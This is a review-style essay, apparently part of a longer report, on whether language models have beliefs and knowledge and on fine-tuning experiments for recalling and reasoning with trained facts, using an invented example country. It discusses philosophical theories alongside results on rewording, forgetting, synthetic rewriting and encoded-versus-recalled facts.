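*Are language models rational?* (2024) rejects as too simple the argument that a model has beliefs because it knows things, such as the capital of France, and whoever knows something believes it. The argument infers the knowledge from the model's correct answers, but a model could answer correctly merely by having the information stored inside it. A printed gazetteer also stores that information, and nobody thinks that the book believes anything.

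What more a model needs depends on what a belief is. Dispositionalists think that to believe something is to be disposed to behave and think in certain ways. Someone who believes that Velm is the capital would send a letter for the government there and infer that the parliament is probably there too. Some dispositionalists add that a believer must be disposed to have certain conscious experiences, such as surprise on hearing that the capital is Dorn. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) considers a range of theories, including some that require beliefs to be representations inside the believer, and concludes that almost all of them allow for beliefs in language agents, which are programs that use a language model to plan and act. The versions of dispositionalism that require conscious experience are the hardest for a model to satisfy, since there is no agreed test for it.

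A model's beliefs might also be rather unlike ours. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) compares them to the beliefs of animals. We can say a dog believes there is a squirrel in the tree without supposing that the dog thinks about squirrels as a zoologist does.

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) set out conditions for belief that researchers can test. An economist can find out what a person believes by letting her choose between a dollar if one claim is true and a dollar if another is. A model can't receive the dollar and might not want it, but researchers can read and alter every number inside it, and they have no such access to a person. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore look for an internal representation of truth, which is a pattern inside the model that marks a sentence as true or false and that the model uses in generating text. They propose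 four conditions for such a representation, each of which it can meet to a greater or lesser degree.

The representation should be accurate, meaning that it mostly marks true sentences as true on questions where we expect the model to do well. True beliefs are supposed to explain why the model performs well on them. But accuracy on a convenient set of sentences proves little. One team had trained a probe, a small program that reads a model's internal state, to tell true sentences such as "Paris is the capital of France" from false ones such as "Penguins can fly". Herrmann and Levinstein found that the probe's accuracy on common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60% when they added negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France". The probe had detected some property that correlated with truth only in the original sentences.

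A language model's beliefs should be coherent. If the model marks "Paris is in France" and "Proust was a French author" as true, it should also mark the two joined by "and" as true, in either order. If it marks "the cup is to the right of the dog" as true, it should also mark "the dog is to the left of the cup" as true. Coherence is easy to test because the tester doesn't need to know which statements are true. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a coherent believer will not think it both even and odd. Coherence is not enough to identify belief, however, because other properties have it too. The property of being believed by most Westerners, for example, is coherent in much the same way as truth.

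The model's representation of truth should be uniform, so that researchers can read it the same way whether the subject is the location of cities or the size of numbers. Herrmann and Levinstein admit that this condition is partly for our convenience. A model that represented truth differently in each subject would still have beliefs in some sense, but we would struggle to find them. They also report weak evidence against uniformity, since some models seem to represent truth differently even for affirmative and negative sentences about cities.

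Finally, the model should use the representation. If researchers tell a model that it is raining and that it can take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple, it should choose the umbrella. If they then alter its internal state so that it represents "umbrellas help keep people dry" as false, and the model switches to the newspaper, the representation was probably functioning as a belief. The printed gazetteer fails this condition most clearly, because it does not use the information it contains.

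People's beliefs are fairly stable from day to day, and one might require the same of a model's beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein hesitate to require this stability across changes in the weights, so a model could acquire a belief through fine-tuning even if it answered differently an hour before. They also concede that accuracy may be the wrong condition for belief in a model trained on specially chosen or artificial text, because such a model could hold false beliefs that are reasonable given its training text. One might ask instead whether its beliefs fit its evidence. We need that concession if we want to say that a model trained on a hoax believes the hoax.

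Other researchers think that behaviour alone can show that a model has beliefs. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, start from the view that a system has a belief if we can predict its actions well by supposing that it is rational and has that belief. They gave models 500 cases in each of three areas: patients who might have kidney disease, players who might secretly be the werewolf in a party game, and social science experiments that might come out either way. For each case they asked 16 questions. Some asked for a probability, and others for a decision, such as whether to test the patient or take a bet at certain odds. They then checked whether a single number z, the model's supposed degree of belief, could account for all the answers. In a simplified form, their formula for a yes-or-no decision is

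logit Pr(yes) = b × (logit z − logit t)

where logit p is the logarithm of the odds p/(1 − p), t is the degree of belief at which the model is equally likely to say yes or no, and b measures how sharply it switches. If t is one third and b is 4, for example, a model with a degree of belief of 0.5 that the patient is ill will order the test 94% of the time. At 0.2 it will do so only 6% of the time.

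Smolin and Wilder estimated z from one kind of answer and used it to predict the other. For the most capable models, their predictions put cases in the right order 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Weaker models were much less predictable. This is fairly good evidence that capable models act on something that works like a degree of belief. The evidence concerns information in the prompt, such as a patient's age and test results, and a model may treat a fact from fine-tuning differently. The same method could be applied to Velm by asking the model for a probability, a bet and a postal address, then checking whether one number fits all three answers.

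Smolin and Wilder also found that a model's degree of belief can change considerably while the model reasons about a case. This suggests that some beliefs are specific to one conversation. A fact that fine-tuning has put into the weights is available in every conversation, so it probably counts as the model's own belief if anything does.

### Whether the model's words are about anything

A model could have neatly organized internal states and still not know what the word "Velm" refers to. Bender and Koller (2020) argue in *Climbing towards NLU* that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn its meaning. They imagine two people stranded on separate islands who send each other messages through an underwater cable. An octopus taps the cable. It can't see either island, but it learns to predict the messages well enough to cut in and impersonate one of the correspondents. The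 impersonation works until the other writes that a bear is attacking her and asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. The octopus has never connected the words "bear" and "stick" with bears and sticks, so it can't work out what would help her.

The story contains a prediction about performance and a claim about meaning. The prediction now looks wrong, because current models give sensible advice about bears. The claim about meaning does not depend on the prediction. An octopus that gave excellent advice would never have encountered a bear, and if meaning requires some connection with the things words refer to, the octopus would still lack that connection.

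Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) reply in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* that words can be connected to the world even if the speaker has had no contact with what they stand for. They compare two cases. In the first, ants happen to leave tracks in the sand that look like "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". In the second, a student named Luke, who has just read that sentence and knows nothing else about Peano, texts it to someone. The ants have said nothing, but Luke has said something false about Peano, since it was Gödel who proved this. Luke's word "Peano" refers to Peano even though the only substantial thing he believes about Peano is true of Gödel instead.

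This example comes from externalism, a philosophical tradition associated with Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam, which holds that a word refers to what it does because of its history. People once gave the name to a man, others learned it from them, and eventually it reached Luke. Putnam pointed out that many people can't tell an elm from a beech, but someone who points at an elm and says "that's a beech" has still said something false about beeches, because he relies on experts to fix what the word means. If this is right, the text that trains a model is more than bare form, since every "Velm" in the gazetteer has a history that leads back to the city.

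Mandelkern and Linzen don't claim to have proved that models' words refer. Luke's word refers because he belongs to a community of speakers, and it is debatable whether a model does. They find it plausible that a speaker must at least intend to use a word as others do, as long as the intention can be as slight and implicit as a small child's, and they leave open whether a model can have it. To illustrate the possibility, they imagine Izzy, who grows up in a sensory deprivation chamber with only a text screen. If Izzy learned to write fluently, we would probably say that he could refer to Peano.

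*Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024) explains how a model's words can refer to things even if the model has no intention to refer. They can refer derivatively, through a causal chain that connects them to the human-written words the model in effect copied. The words in a photocopy of the gazetteer, for example, plainly refer to Velm. But the photocopier knows nothing about Velm, so if a model's words refer only in the way a copy's do, their reference is no evidence that the model believes or knows anything.

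The externalist reply is also limited because it answers a slightly different question from Bender and Koller's. They ask whether a system can learn how words relate to meanings, while Mandelkern and Linzen ask whether the system's words have that relation, regardless of what it has learned. Luke's case shows that reference requires little understanding. A model could refer to Velm, and even state truly that it is the capital, while understanding it as poorly as Luke understands Peano. Establishing that a model's words refer therefore removes one obstacle to its having knowledge, but knowledge requires much more than reference.

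Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, thinks models grasp more than this. Models trained separately on different languages organize their words so similarly that researchers can match their vocabularies without a dictionary. He takes this as evidence that a model's internal arrangement of concepts reflects something outside its own training text. He thinks this arrangement is suited to fixing what colour words refer to, while chains of communication more naturally fix what proper names refer to. What "Velm" refers to would then depend mainly on the word's history, while what "capital" refers to could depend partly on how the model relates capitals to countries, governments and embassies.

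Søgaard also discusses the view that only chatbots refer, because people have trained them with feedback. He objects that feedback might leave a model's weights unchanged if the model was already doing as well as it could. The view would then imply that the trained copy refers and an identical untrained copy does not, which he considers absurd. Externalists may not find this absurd. Putnam imagined a planet just like Earth except that the liquid in its rivers has a different chemical composition. He held that the people there mean something different by "water" even if nobody on either planet knows any chemistry. On his view, history can affect meaning in ways that no inspection of the speaker would reveal.

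If externalism is right, experiments that use invented facts can show whether fine-tuning produces something that works like knowledge, but not whether a model has come to know anything. An invented country has no history, so its name refers to nothing, and a model trained on the name of its capital has not learned a truth about any place. Showing that a model has gained knowledge would require a real fact that was absent from its earlier training data.

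### Inherited corrections and fresh errors

Reynolds grants that models' words refer. He points out that the octopus and Izzy, though used to support opposite conclusions about reference, have the same practical problem. Both depend almost entirely on text, so neither can notice an error unless someone writes about it.

He therefore separates two ways in which the facts can constrain what a system says. He calls the first "derivative answerability". Geographers have corrected old maps, editors have corrected geographers, and readers have pointed out editors' mistakes. A model trained on the resulting text benefits from this checking, although it did none of it. The benefit depends on what people were checking for. Writers of propaganda also revise carefully, but to suit the party, so a model trained on their work inherits corrections that may lead away from the truth.

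The second is live answerability, which requires a route by which a new discrepancy can affect the current answer. Looking things up can provide such a route where finished training cannot, but Reynolds thinks reliable correction takes more than access to a document. If Ardenia moved its capital to Dorn, the news would have to reach the system, and the system would have to detect the conflict with its old answer, "Velm". The check would have to be independent of the original error, so a second copy of the old gazetteer would not help. The conflict would also have to be specific enough to show what needs changing, and the answer would then have to change. All of this may happen when a user corrects a chatbot, but the correction usually lasts only for that conversation.

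A model without a live route may still know things. A woman who reads in the gazetteer that Velm is the capital and then spends the winter at a polar station without news still knows the capital, provided it has not changed. Reynolds allows that text alone can support real epistemic achievements. His distinction is more useful for predicting when a model's answers will be wrong than for ruling out knowledge. Errors should be more common for recent events and exact measurements than for facts that many texts have recorded for decades.

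He still denies that the model has the standing of a hearer, but Evelyn the eavesdropper lacks that standing too, and she can learn that the ice cream shop is open. Perhaps more importantly, Reynolds predicts that training will preserve general patterns in testimony better than particulars, such as who said something, where they published it and what reasons there were to doubt it. If so, a model could easily retain "Velm" but lose all trace of the gazetteer, and it could not then reconsider its answer on learning that the gazetteer was unreliable.

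### Reliable processes and reasons

Whether it matters that the model has lost track of the gazetteer depends on what justification is. Reliabilists such as Alvin Goldman require only that a belief come from a process that usually yields truths, so for them it need not matter. A person with good eyesight is justified in believing that there is a chair in front of her even if she has never wondered whether her eyes are reliable. Similarly, if fine-tuning on gazetteers tends to give a model true beliefs, the model can be justified in believing that Velm is the capital, whatever it can output about gazetteers.

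It is hard to say which process we are judging. Philosophers call this the generality problem, and Reynolds notes that it is severe for language models because so many stages of training and use contribute to an answer. Suppose, for illustration, that a model is right 98% of the time about capitals it learned from gazetteers, 85% of the time about all facts from fine-tuning, and 60% of the time about small countries. The answer "Velm" belongs to all three groups, so how well justified it looks depends on which one we pick. Reynolds suggests describing the process by its actual parts, such as the texts used, the checks applied to them and any tools available, before looking at the results. An experimenter could do this fairly easily for a single round of fine-tuning, though the model's pretraining would remain hard to describe.

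Hila (2024), in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, thinks that reliability is necessary for knowledge but not enough for the best kind. He borrows Ernest Sosa's distinction between animal knowledge, which comes from reliable processes, and reflective knowledge, which also requires some awareness of why one's beliefs are reliable. A student who accepts Pythagoras's theorem because it is in the textbook has relied on a good source, but one who follows the proof can see for herself why it is true. Hila grants models something like animal knowledge. On his view, they reliably pass on what people have already reasoned out, but have no access to the reasons why their information is well founded.

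There is no proof that Velm is the capital of Ardenia, so nobody can know it in the way that the second student knows the theorem. Hila accepts that everyone takes most of their beliefs from others, and for such cases he requires only that people who lack the reasons themselves consistently evaluate the reliability of their sources. A person with reflective knowledge of the capital could therefore say that she read it in a gazetteer and explain why gazetteers are usually right about such things.

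A chatbot can easily produce a sentence of this kind, but the sentence may not describe the real basis of its answer. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) asked four fairly small models to choose between options, such as two drugs rated low, medium or high for efficacy, safety, durability and how well patients stick to them. They estimated from each model's past choices how much weight it gave each attribute, and these weights predicted its new choices about 80% of the time. However, the attribute a model named as most important matched the estimate only 61% of the time. The models almost never named an irrelevant attribute, such as the symmetry of the packaging, so they weren't answering at random. In some of the mismatches, the estimate may have been wrong and the model right. Even so, a model's statement of its reasons is only moderate evidence of what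 they were.

Other results are more favourable to models. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) reviews earlier work in which models could sometimes state a rule they had picked up from training without being told it, and could predict their own behaviour better than other models could. It also warns that a model may appear to know itself without having real access to what is going on inside it. For example, because people generally trust gazetteers, a model might say that it does too, and be right by coincidence. Hila's claim that models entirely lack reflective knowledge therefore seems too strong, but nobody has shown that a model can reliably report why it believes a particular fact.

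People are often poor at this too. Most adults who know that Canberra is the capital of Australia couldn't say where they learned it. If reflective knowledge requires remembering one's source, they don't have it, and it would be unfair to ask more of a model. But a person who has forgotten her source may still have some idea of how she could have learned the fact, and would become less confident if she found out that her old atlases were unreliable. It seems reasonable to apply that standard to models as well.

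### Who would say that the model knows the capital

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a capable model on several hundred articles by careful geographers. Afterwards, the model answers "Velm" however someone asks for the capital of Ardenia, sends letters for the country's government to Velm, and denies that the capital is Dorn.

Smolin and Wilder would have most of what they need to say that the model believes Velm is the capital. Herrmann and Levinstein would also want to find an internal representation that marks the statement as true, and to see the letters go elsewhere when researchers alter that representation. A reliabilist who accepted that the model had the belief would say it knows the capital as long as fine-tuning on articles like these mostly produces true beliefs, even if the model could not name a single article.

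Hila would call this animal knowledge at best. He would credit the model with reflective knowledge only if it had some grasp of why the articles are trustworthy and that grasp affected its answer. One could test this by telling the model that the geographers had invented their results. If the model still answered "Velm" with the same confidence and had no other grounds for it, it would fail the test, even if it could explain why geographers deserve trust.

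Bender and Koller would not be satisfied by any amount of success with text from a model trained only on text. Their argument does not rule out a model that had also learned from photographs of the city. Mandelkern and Linzen would ask whether the model belongs to the community that uses the name "Velm". If it does, they would see no special obstacle to its knowing things about a place it has never encountered. Reynolds would accept that the geographers' care helps explain why the model is right, but would expect it to keep answering "Velm" after the government had moved.

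The reliabilist's standard fits our ordinary judgments about people better than the others do, because we readily say that someone knows a country's capital even if she has forgotten how she learned it. It is still demanding for a fine-tuned model, which must first have acquired a belief about Ardenia's capital. A model that learned only the sentence "The capital of Ardenia is Velm" would not have acquired that belief.

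## Experiments on recalling a trained fact in other words

A model that can't answer a reworded question may never have learned the fact, or may have learned it but be unable to retrieve it. Researchers have tried to tell these two failures apart and to find training texts that prevent both.

### Teaching the form of the request first

Jang and colleagues separated learning the form of a request from learning the facts by teaching the form first. They used Pythia-410M, a model with 410 million weights, and 2,000 invented pairs of countries and capitals.

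In the first stage, the researchers trained two copies of the model on 1,000 of the pairs, using the same amount of text for each copy. The statement-only model got each pair only as a plain statement. The five-form model got each pair as a statement, a labelled entry ("Capital of A: B"), a question with its answer, a short dialogue and a command ("Name the capital of A: B"). In the second stage, they trained both copies on the other 1,000 pairs, which appeared about eleven times each, only as statements, scattered among Wikipedia passages. They then asked both copies for 300 of the new capitals in eight wordings. The second stage was identical for both copies, so any difference between them had to come from the first, which didn't include the new countries.

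These are the shares of correct answers, with Ardenia standing in for the invented countries:

| Request | Statement-only model | Five-form model |
|---|---|---|
| The capital of Ardenia is | 99.5% | 99.7% |
| I know that the capital of Ardenia is | 98.7% | 99.8% |
| The city that is the capital of Ardenia is | 89.5% | 80.1% |
| The capital city of Ardenia is | 88.5% | 88.5% |
| Ardenia's capital is | 3.9% | 16.5% |
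| The capital of Ardenia: | 2.4% | 99.3% |
| - Capital of Ardenia: | 0.0% | 97.7% |
| Ardenia capital: | 0.0% | 22.7% |

When prompted with the trained wording, the two models assigned about the same probability to the correct capital, so the five-form model had not simply learned the new facts better. The statement-only model still scored zero on the list entry after four times as much second-stage training, so too little training does not explain its failure either.

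The 97.7% is a little less impressive than it looks, because the list entry differs only by a dash from the labelled entry that the five-form model had been trained on. That model scored only 16.5% and 22.7% on "Ardenia's capital is" and "Ardenia capital:", the two requests that shared no pair of neighboring tokens with anything in the first stage. It had learned to answer a set of related requests, but people can ask for a capital in many other ways.

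The most surprising result comes from a control in which the first stage taught wrong answers. Jang and colleagues paired every country with some other country's capital, and wrote all the pairs as labelled entries. After the usual second stage, the model gave the right capital for 63.9% of the new countries when asked in list form. First-stage training on currencies instead of capitals gave 90.0%. The wrong-answer model had practised one form of request and not five, which may be why it did worse than the five-form model, so the lower score doesn't show that the errors themselves did any harm. It had picked up how to respond to a label followed by a colon, much as a child could learn from a quiz book full of mistakes what sort of answer a quiz wants. (This is close to the idea of superficial alignment, on which training with sample answers mostly teaches a format for what a model already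 knows.)

A developer could get much of the benefit by writing only a small share of the facts in several forms. When the researchers wrote 5% of the new facts in all five forms and left the rest as statements, the model answered list requests correctly for 38.1% of the facts it had seen only as statements. With 20% of the facts in all five forms, the figure was 74.4%. When they instead reworded 5% of the facts as other full sentences, such as "Ardenia's capital is Velm", it was 0.3%.

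### The state just before the answer

The statement-only model's score depended almost entirely on how the request ended. Changing the list entry's colon to "is", to make "- Capital of Ardenia is", raised the score from 0% to 94.8%. Adding 30 tokens of unrelated text before the request made little difference. *User as Engram* (2026) reports a similar pattern with a different technique, which writes single facts directly into a small part of a model. The researchers wrote four facts in one phrasing each and tested five rewordings of each. The model answered 10 of the 20 correctly, mainly those that ended in the same words as the original phrasing. After the researchers wrote each fact in all five phrasings, the model answered the other ten correctly too.

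Because the last words mattered, Jang and colleagues examined what happens inside the model at that point. At each token, a model computes a vector, or long list of numbers, and revises it layer by layer. They call the vector at the last token before the answer the context state. They ran the statement-only model on "The capital of Ardenia is", copied the context state from an early layer, and used it to replace the corresponding state while the model processed the list entry. Accuracy on the list entry rose from 0% to 96.3%. The reverse swap, which put the list entry's state into the trained wording, cut accuracy from 99.7% to 2.3%. Inserting a random state of the same size did not restore any accuracy.

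A state copied from a request about a different country worked almost as well (95.1%), and so did one from a request for a currency (94.6%). In each case the model produced the capital of the country named in the list entry, so the copied state did not need to contain the word "Velm". The fact must therefore have been in the model already, and the copied state only enabled the model to retrieve it.

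The researchers also trained the statement-only model on the usual second-stage sentences while pushing its context state toward those that other forms of request produce, then tested it without this interference. It answered 94.3% of requests of the form "The capital of Ardenia:", compared with 2.4% after ordinary training and 10.0% after random pushes of the same size. The training sentences were the same in all three cases, so how a model can later recall a fact depends partly on the state it was in when it learned the fact.

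A wrong answer therefore doesn't show that a model failed to learn what someone told it. An experimenter who asked the statement-only model for capitals in list form would have reported that fine-tuning taught it nothing. It is less clear that the model knew the capitals all along. It knew very little if knowledge means getting things right in the situations that call for it, because it needed the question to end in one particular way. The case that it knew them is stronger if knowledge means having a true belief from a reliable source, although a belief that the model can use in only one wording is a strange sort of belief.

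### Facts that seem forgotten

A model's failure to answer can also mislead when the model has forgotten something. O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, taught a Qwen3 model with 4 billion weights a series of invented facts, one after another. One was that a metal called zorvathine melts when it gets colder than −10 °C. In one condition they repeated each fact in two fixed formats, and in the other they used 24 varied examples, including paraphrases, questions with answers, and contrasts with what people normally believe. After twenty facts, the model trained by repetition correctly answered 1% of questions about the first nineteen, compared with 46% for the model trained on varied examples.

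The repetition model retained some trace of the early facts. In the 54 cases where it failed every question about a fact, the sentence stating that fact typically kept 69% of its log-probability gain from training. Many of the wrong answers contained material from a fact the model had learned later, as if it gave the later answer regardless of the question.

This is weaker evidence than the swaps of Jang and colleagues. A sentence can stay fairly probable even when no one can recover the fact from the model, and O'Neill and colleagues did not try to recover it. They also note that 24 steps of training on one repeated sentence change the weights more than 24 steps on varied examples, which may explain some of the difference in forgetting.

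The experiments showed that how well a model remembers a fact depends mostly on how later facts are taught. A model learned one fact, through either varied examples or repetition, then learned ten more before being tested on the first. When the later facts came with varied examples, the model correctly answered 44% to 48% of questions about the first fact, however it had learned that fact. When the later facts were taught by repetition, it correctly answered 8% to 9%. A model could therefore learn a gazetteer entry well and become unable to use it after a developer trains it on something else by repetition.

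### One biography or five

The idea that variety helps goes back to Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), who made up 100,000 people for *Physics of Language Models* and gave each a six-sentence biography covering date of birth, city of birth, university, subject studied, employer and place of work. They trained small models from scratch on the biographies, fine-tuned them on questions and answers about half the people, and then asked the same kinds of question about the other half.

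When trained on a single biography per person, the models learned the text almost perfectly, correctly predicting the first token of each detail more than 99% of the time. They also learned the answers for the people in the fine-tuning set, but correctly answered only 9.7% of questions about everyone else. A larger model did no better, even after training on each biography more than a thousand times.

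Variety repaired this, and the order of the sentences mattered at least as much as their wording:

| Biographies of each person | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| One | 9.7% |
| Five, worded differently, in the same order | 41% |
| Five, worded identically, in shuffled order | 70% |
| Five, worded differently and shuffled | 96.6% |

Allen-Zhu and Li attribute the result to whether a model linked each detail to the person's name or to the details before it. They trained simple classifiers to read the details from a model's internal state as it processed a biography. With one biography per person, the classifier could identify the employer only just before the employer's name. The model had apparently learned something like "whoever was born on October 2, 1996, grew up in Princeton and studied at MIT works for Meta", so the person's name alone was not enough to recall the employer. With five varied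 biographies, the classifier could read all six details as soon as the name appeared. This also explains why the single-biography models did best on dates of birth, at 33%, since the date always came directly after the name.

The two experiments show different obstacles. In the biographies, the model linked a detail to the wrong cue. Later practice with questions didn't help, because the model had not linked the name to the detail. In the sentences about capitals, the country appeared right next to the capital and the model linked them properly, but it could use the link only after certain endings. Practice with requests about other facts helped with the capitals.

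Allen-Zhu and Li found two other remedies. One was to mix the questions about half the people into the original training instead of adding them afterwards, which gave 86.6% accuracy on questions about the other half, even with one biography each. The other was to write several biographies for some people, whom they call celebrities, which also raised accuracy for the people with only one. Ordinary pretraining text describes famous people and places in many ways, so a model fine-tuned on a short article about Ardenia may benefit from the varied descriptions of France in its pretraining text.

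### Rewriting the source

A developer who has only one gazetteer about Ardenia can have a language model rewrite it to produce more training text. Yang, Band and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic Continued Pretraining*, tried this with 265 articles and short books, totaling about 1.3 million tokens. They tested Llama 3 8B, a model with 8 billion weights, on multiple-choice questions about these texts without letting it consult the texts. Before this training, it scored 39.5%, where random guessing would give 25%. Training on the original texts lowered its score slightly. Training on paraphrases raised it a little, but extra paraphrases soon stopped helping much.

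A method called EntiGraph worked better. It uses a stronger model, GPT-4, to list the people, places and ideas in a text, and then to write about how pairs and triples of them relate according to the text. This produced 455 million tokens, 350 times as many as in the original texts. The model scored 56.2% after training on them.

It may seem odd that a model can learn more from a rewritten text than from the text itself, since the rewriting adds no information. Yang and colleagues suggest that it rearranges information. Suppose a gazetteer states on one page that Velm is the capital of Ardenia, and on another that Ardenia's currency is the crown. A model may learn both without connecting Velm with crowns. When the rewriting model reaches the pair "Velm" and "crown", it writes that shops in Velm take crowns, and the trained model can then learn this directly. In a simplified form of their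 mathematical model, the share of relations that the trained model knows after t rounds of rewriting is

p + C(1 − (1 − a)^t)

where p is the share that the source states outright, C is the further share that one can work out by chaining its statements together, and a is the chance that a single round covers any given one of these. If p is 0.1, C is 0.5 and a is 0.001, the model knows 10% of relations at first, 42% after 1,000 rounds and nearly 60% after 5,000. It never gets past 60%, because rewriting can't supply what doesn't follow from the book.

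The rewritten text is no longer quite the testimony of the book's authors. If GPT-4 wrote almost every token, the model trained on it seems more like a pupil whose teacher has read the book. GPT-4 may also have added information from elsewhere, since it could already answer 51.3% of the questions without seeing the texts.

Lin, Berges and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading*, largely avoided this problem by having the model write its own study material. Shown a document, the model first proposes ways to study it, such as making a timeline, relating a fact to something familiar, or explaining it to a beginner. It then carries out each proposal, and the results become its training text. They tested this on obscure questions with answers in Wikipedia, giving each method that generated text about 4 billion words:

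| Training of Llama 3.1 8B | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 7% |
| Repeating the articles | 16% |
| Paraphrases | 26% |
| Generated questions and answers | 48% |
| Active reading | 66% |

For the last figure, the researchers had told the model what sort of quiz to expect, but it still reached 63% without that hint. Lin and colleagues think active reading probably worked best because it produced the most varied text. Its advantage didn't come merely from mentioning the right answers more often. In a sample of questions they checked, most methods covered nearly all the answers, and the generated questions covered the most. The smaller model scored slightly lower (62%) when trained on text from a model with 70 billion weights than when trained on its own, so the benefit didn't depend on having a more knowledgeable model write the text.

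These experiments don't show how much of the 66% was new to the model. Wikipedia is in the pretraining text of every major language model, and Lin and colleagues chose it partly for that reason. Llama had probably been trained on each article several times and could still answer only 7% of the questions. Active reading may have taught it the facts or made facts it already had easier to recall. The difference matters a great deal for whether fine-tuning gives a model knowledge it lacked, though it hardly matters for the practical purpose of getting right answers.

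Developers now use rewritten text to train large models. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes a model whose developers, citing Allen-Zhu and Li, rewrote encyclopedias and other factual pages. One version retells, in the style of a chronicle, how Peter the Great founded a city in 1703. In a short training run, extending the rewriting to a broader set of web pages raised the score on a test of factual questions by about 3 percentage points. There is less agreement about how best to rewrite the text. *SPA* (2026) found that a small, fixed set of well-designed rewriting instructions matched or beat several more elaborate methods.

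### Articles, questions and translations

Questions with answers are another kind of rewriting, and they change the task as well as the wording. Zhao and colleagues found that Gemini models learned more from questions than from articles when the amount of text per fact was roughly constant. They trained nearly 700 models on 20, 200 or 4,000 facts and gave each model six tests. They also checked that the test items were not too hard by confirming that a model without this training passed every item five times out of five when the facts were in its prompt.

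Models generally did best on tests that resembled their training. The exception was that training on questions and answers prepared a model better for filling in blanks in an encyclopedia article than training on such articles did, while training on articles did not prepare a model for questions. Zhao and colleagues are not sure why, but they suspect that models have trouble retrieving one fact from the middle of a long document. That would fit the biographies, where a model could recall a detail only by first going through the details before it.

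Models also learned categories, such as which fossils occur near which others, more easily than numbers, such as how many yellow cards a referee had shown. Their wrong numbers were usually about the right size. One model, asked how many people had donated to a campaign, wrote 912 when the answer was 578. A model trained on a gazetteer might similarly learn that Velm has a few hundred thousand inhabitants but get the exact figure wrong. It would then have learned something true from the entry, but less than the entry contained. Accuracy also fell as the number of facts grew from 20 to 4,000, even though the training text grew in proportion.

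Jan, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Data Doping or True Intelligence?*, compared four training tasks using 126 real facts about events of 2024, such as the Olympic Games and the fall of the Assad regime. They trained five models, one task at a time, to answer questions about the facts, fill in blanks, translate them from French into English, or convert them into a structured data format. The test questions shared no words with the training questions except necessary names. After training on questions, the models answered 45% to 61% of the test questions correctly, compared with 21% to 40% after filling in blanks, 12% to 22% after translation and 7% to 29% after conversion. Most of the models would have scored 5% to 10% without training, so translating a fact taught them little. Larger models learned more. With question training, accuracy rose from 38% for a model with 1.5 billion weights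 to 72% for one with 72 billion.

Jan and colleagues conclude that a model retains more when the task requires it to comprehend the content. A simpler explanation is that a model learns little from a task when it can copy the fact from the prompt. In a translation exercise, the French sentence already contains "Velm", the name of Ardenia's capital, so the model gives that word a high probability and training on it changes the weights very little. A question about Ardenia's capital doesn't contain the answer, so training on it changes the model more. The two explanations could be tested with a task that requires comprehension but includes the fact in the prompt, such as judging whether a paragraph about Velm contradicts itself. If comprehension matters most, this task should teach the fact well.

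Developers still have reason to train on documents as well as questions. In *Synthetic Mixed Training*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) suggest that a model learns facts mainly from documents and learns how to recall them mainly from questions. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on rewritten versions of the texts that Yang and colleagues had used. Adding questions about unrelated medical records improved its answers about these texts, compared with training on the rewritten documents alone. The medical questions contained nothing about the texts, so they must have taught something more general, as the currencies did for Jang and colleagues. Questions about the texts themselves helped even more, so questions evidently teach some facts too. With an equal mixture of documents and questions, the model kept improving up to 700 million tokens, by which point the gains from either kind alone had levelled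 off.

The questions worked well only when the answers included a short explanation. An answer like "Velm, which has been the seat of government since the war" states a fact explicitly, unlike the one-word answer "Velm". The most effective training questions may therefore be those whose answers include some testimony.

### Invented capitals and real facts

Jang and colleagues gave up some realism by using invented capitals. Each fact was one short sentence with one short answer, and no other text mentioned the country. A real gazetteer spreads information over paragraphs, uses pronouns, and describes places that other books also describe, sometimes differently. The researchers also did not vary who was supposed to have written the sentences, so a model could pass all their tests even if it accepted claims from any source.

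Small models may also exaggerate the problem. Without any first-stage practice in other forms, Qwen2.5-1.5B answered 60.3% of the list requests that Pythia-410M always failed, presumably because its pretraining had already taught it to handle lists. Size alone doesn't explain this, since Llama-3.2-1B and the larger Pythia-1.4B scored below 5%. O'Neill and colleagues found that soon after repeated training on a statement, their Qwen3 model did well on direct and reworded questions but had much more trouble using the fact.

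Much larger models also fail to produce some facts they have encoded. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as encoded if a model could supply it at the point where it occurs in the original passage, either by continuing the text or by answering a question placed there. They counted it as known if the model could answer four questions about it, two of them in the reverse direction. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had encoded 95% to 98% of the facts, but without reasoning first they failed to recall 25% to 33%.

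The definitions account for some of that gap. A model encodes a fact if it passes either of two tests, but knows it only if it passes all four tests for knowledge. If a model had a 90% chance of passing each test, independently of the others, it would encode 99% of facts and know 66%. In practice, a model that can answer one question about a fact is more likely to answer another, which makes the effect smaller.

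Better evidence comes from letting the models reason before they answer. With no new information in the prompt, they recovered 40% to 65% of the facts they had encoded but couldn't recall directly. They may have worked out a few of these from other facts. Calderon and colleagues compare the rest to a name on the tip of one's tongue, and we don't usually say that someone in that position never learned the name.

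## Experiments on reasoning with a trained fact

Someone who reads that Velm is the capital of Ardenia can normally reason from that fact as well as rephrase it. She can say which country has Velm as its capital, and if she also knows that the river Sorn flows through Velm, she can work out that the Sorn flows through Ardenia's capital. A fine-tuned model that recalls both statements perfectly may still fail to make these inferences.

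### The reversal curse

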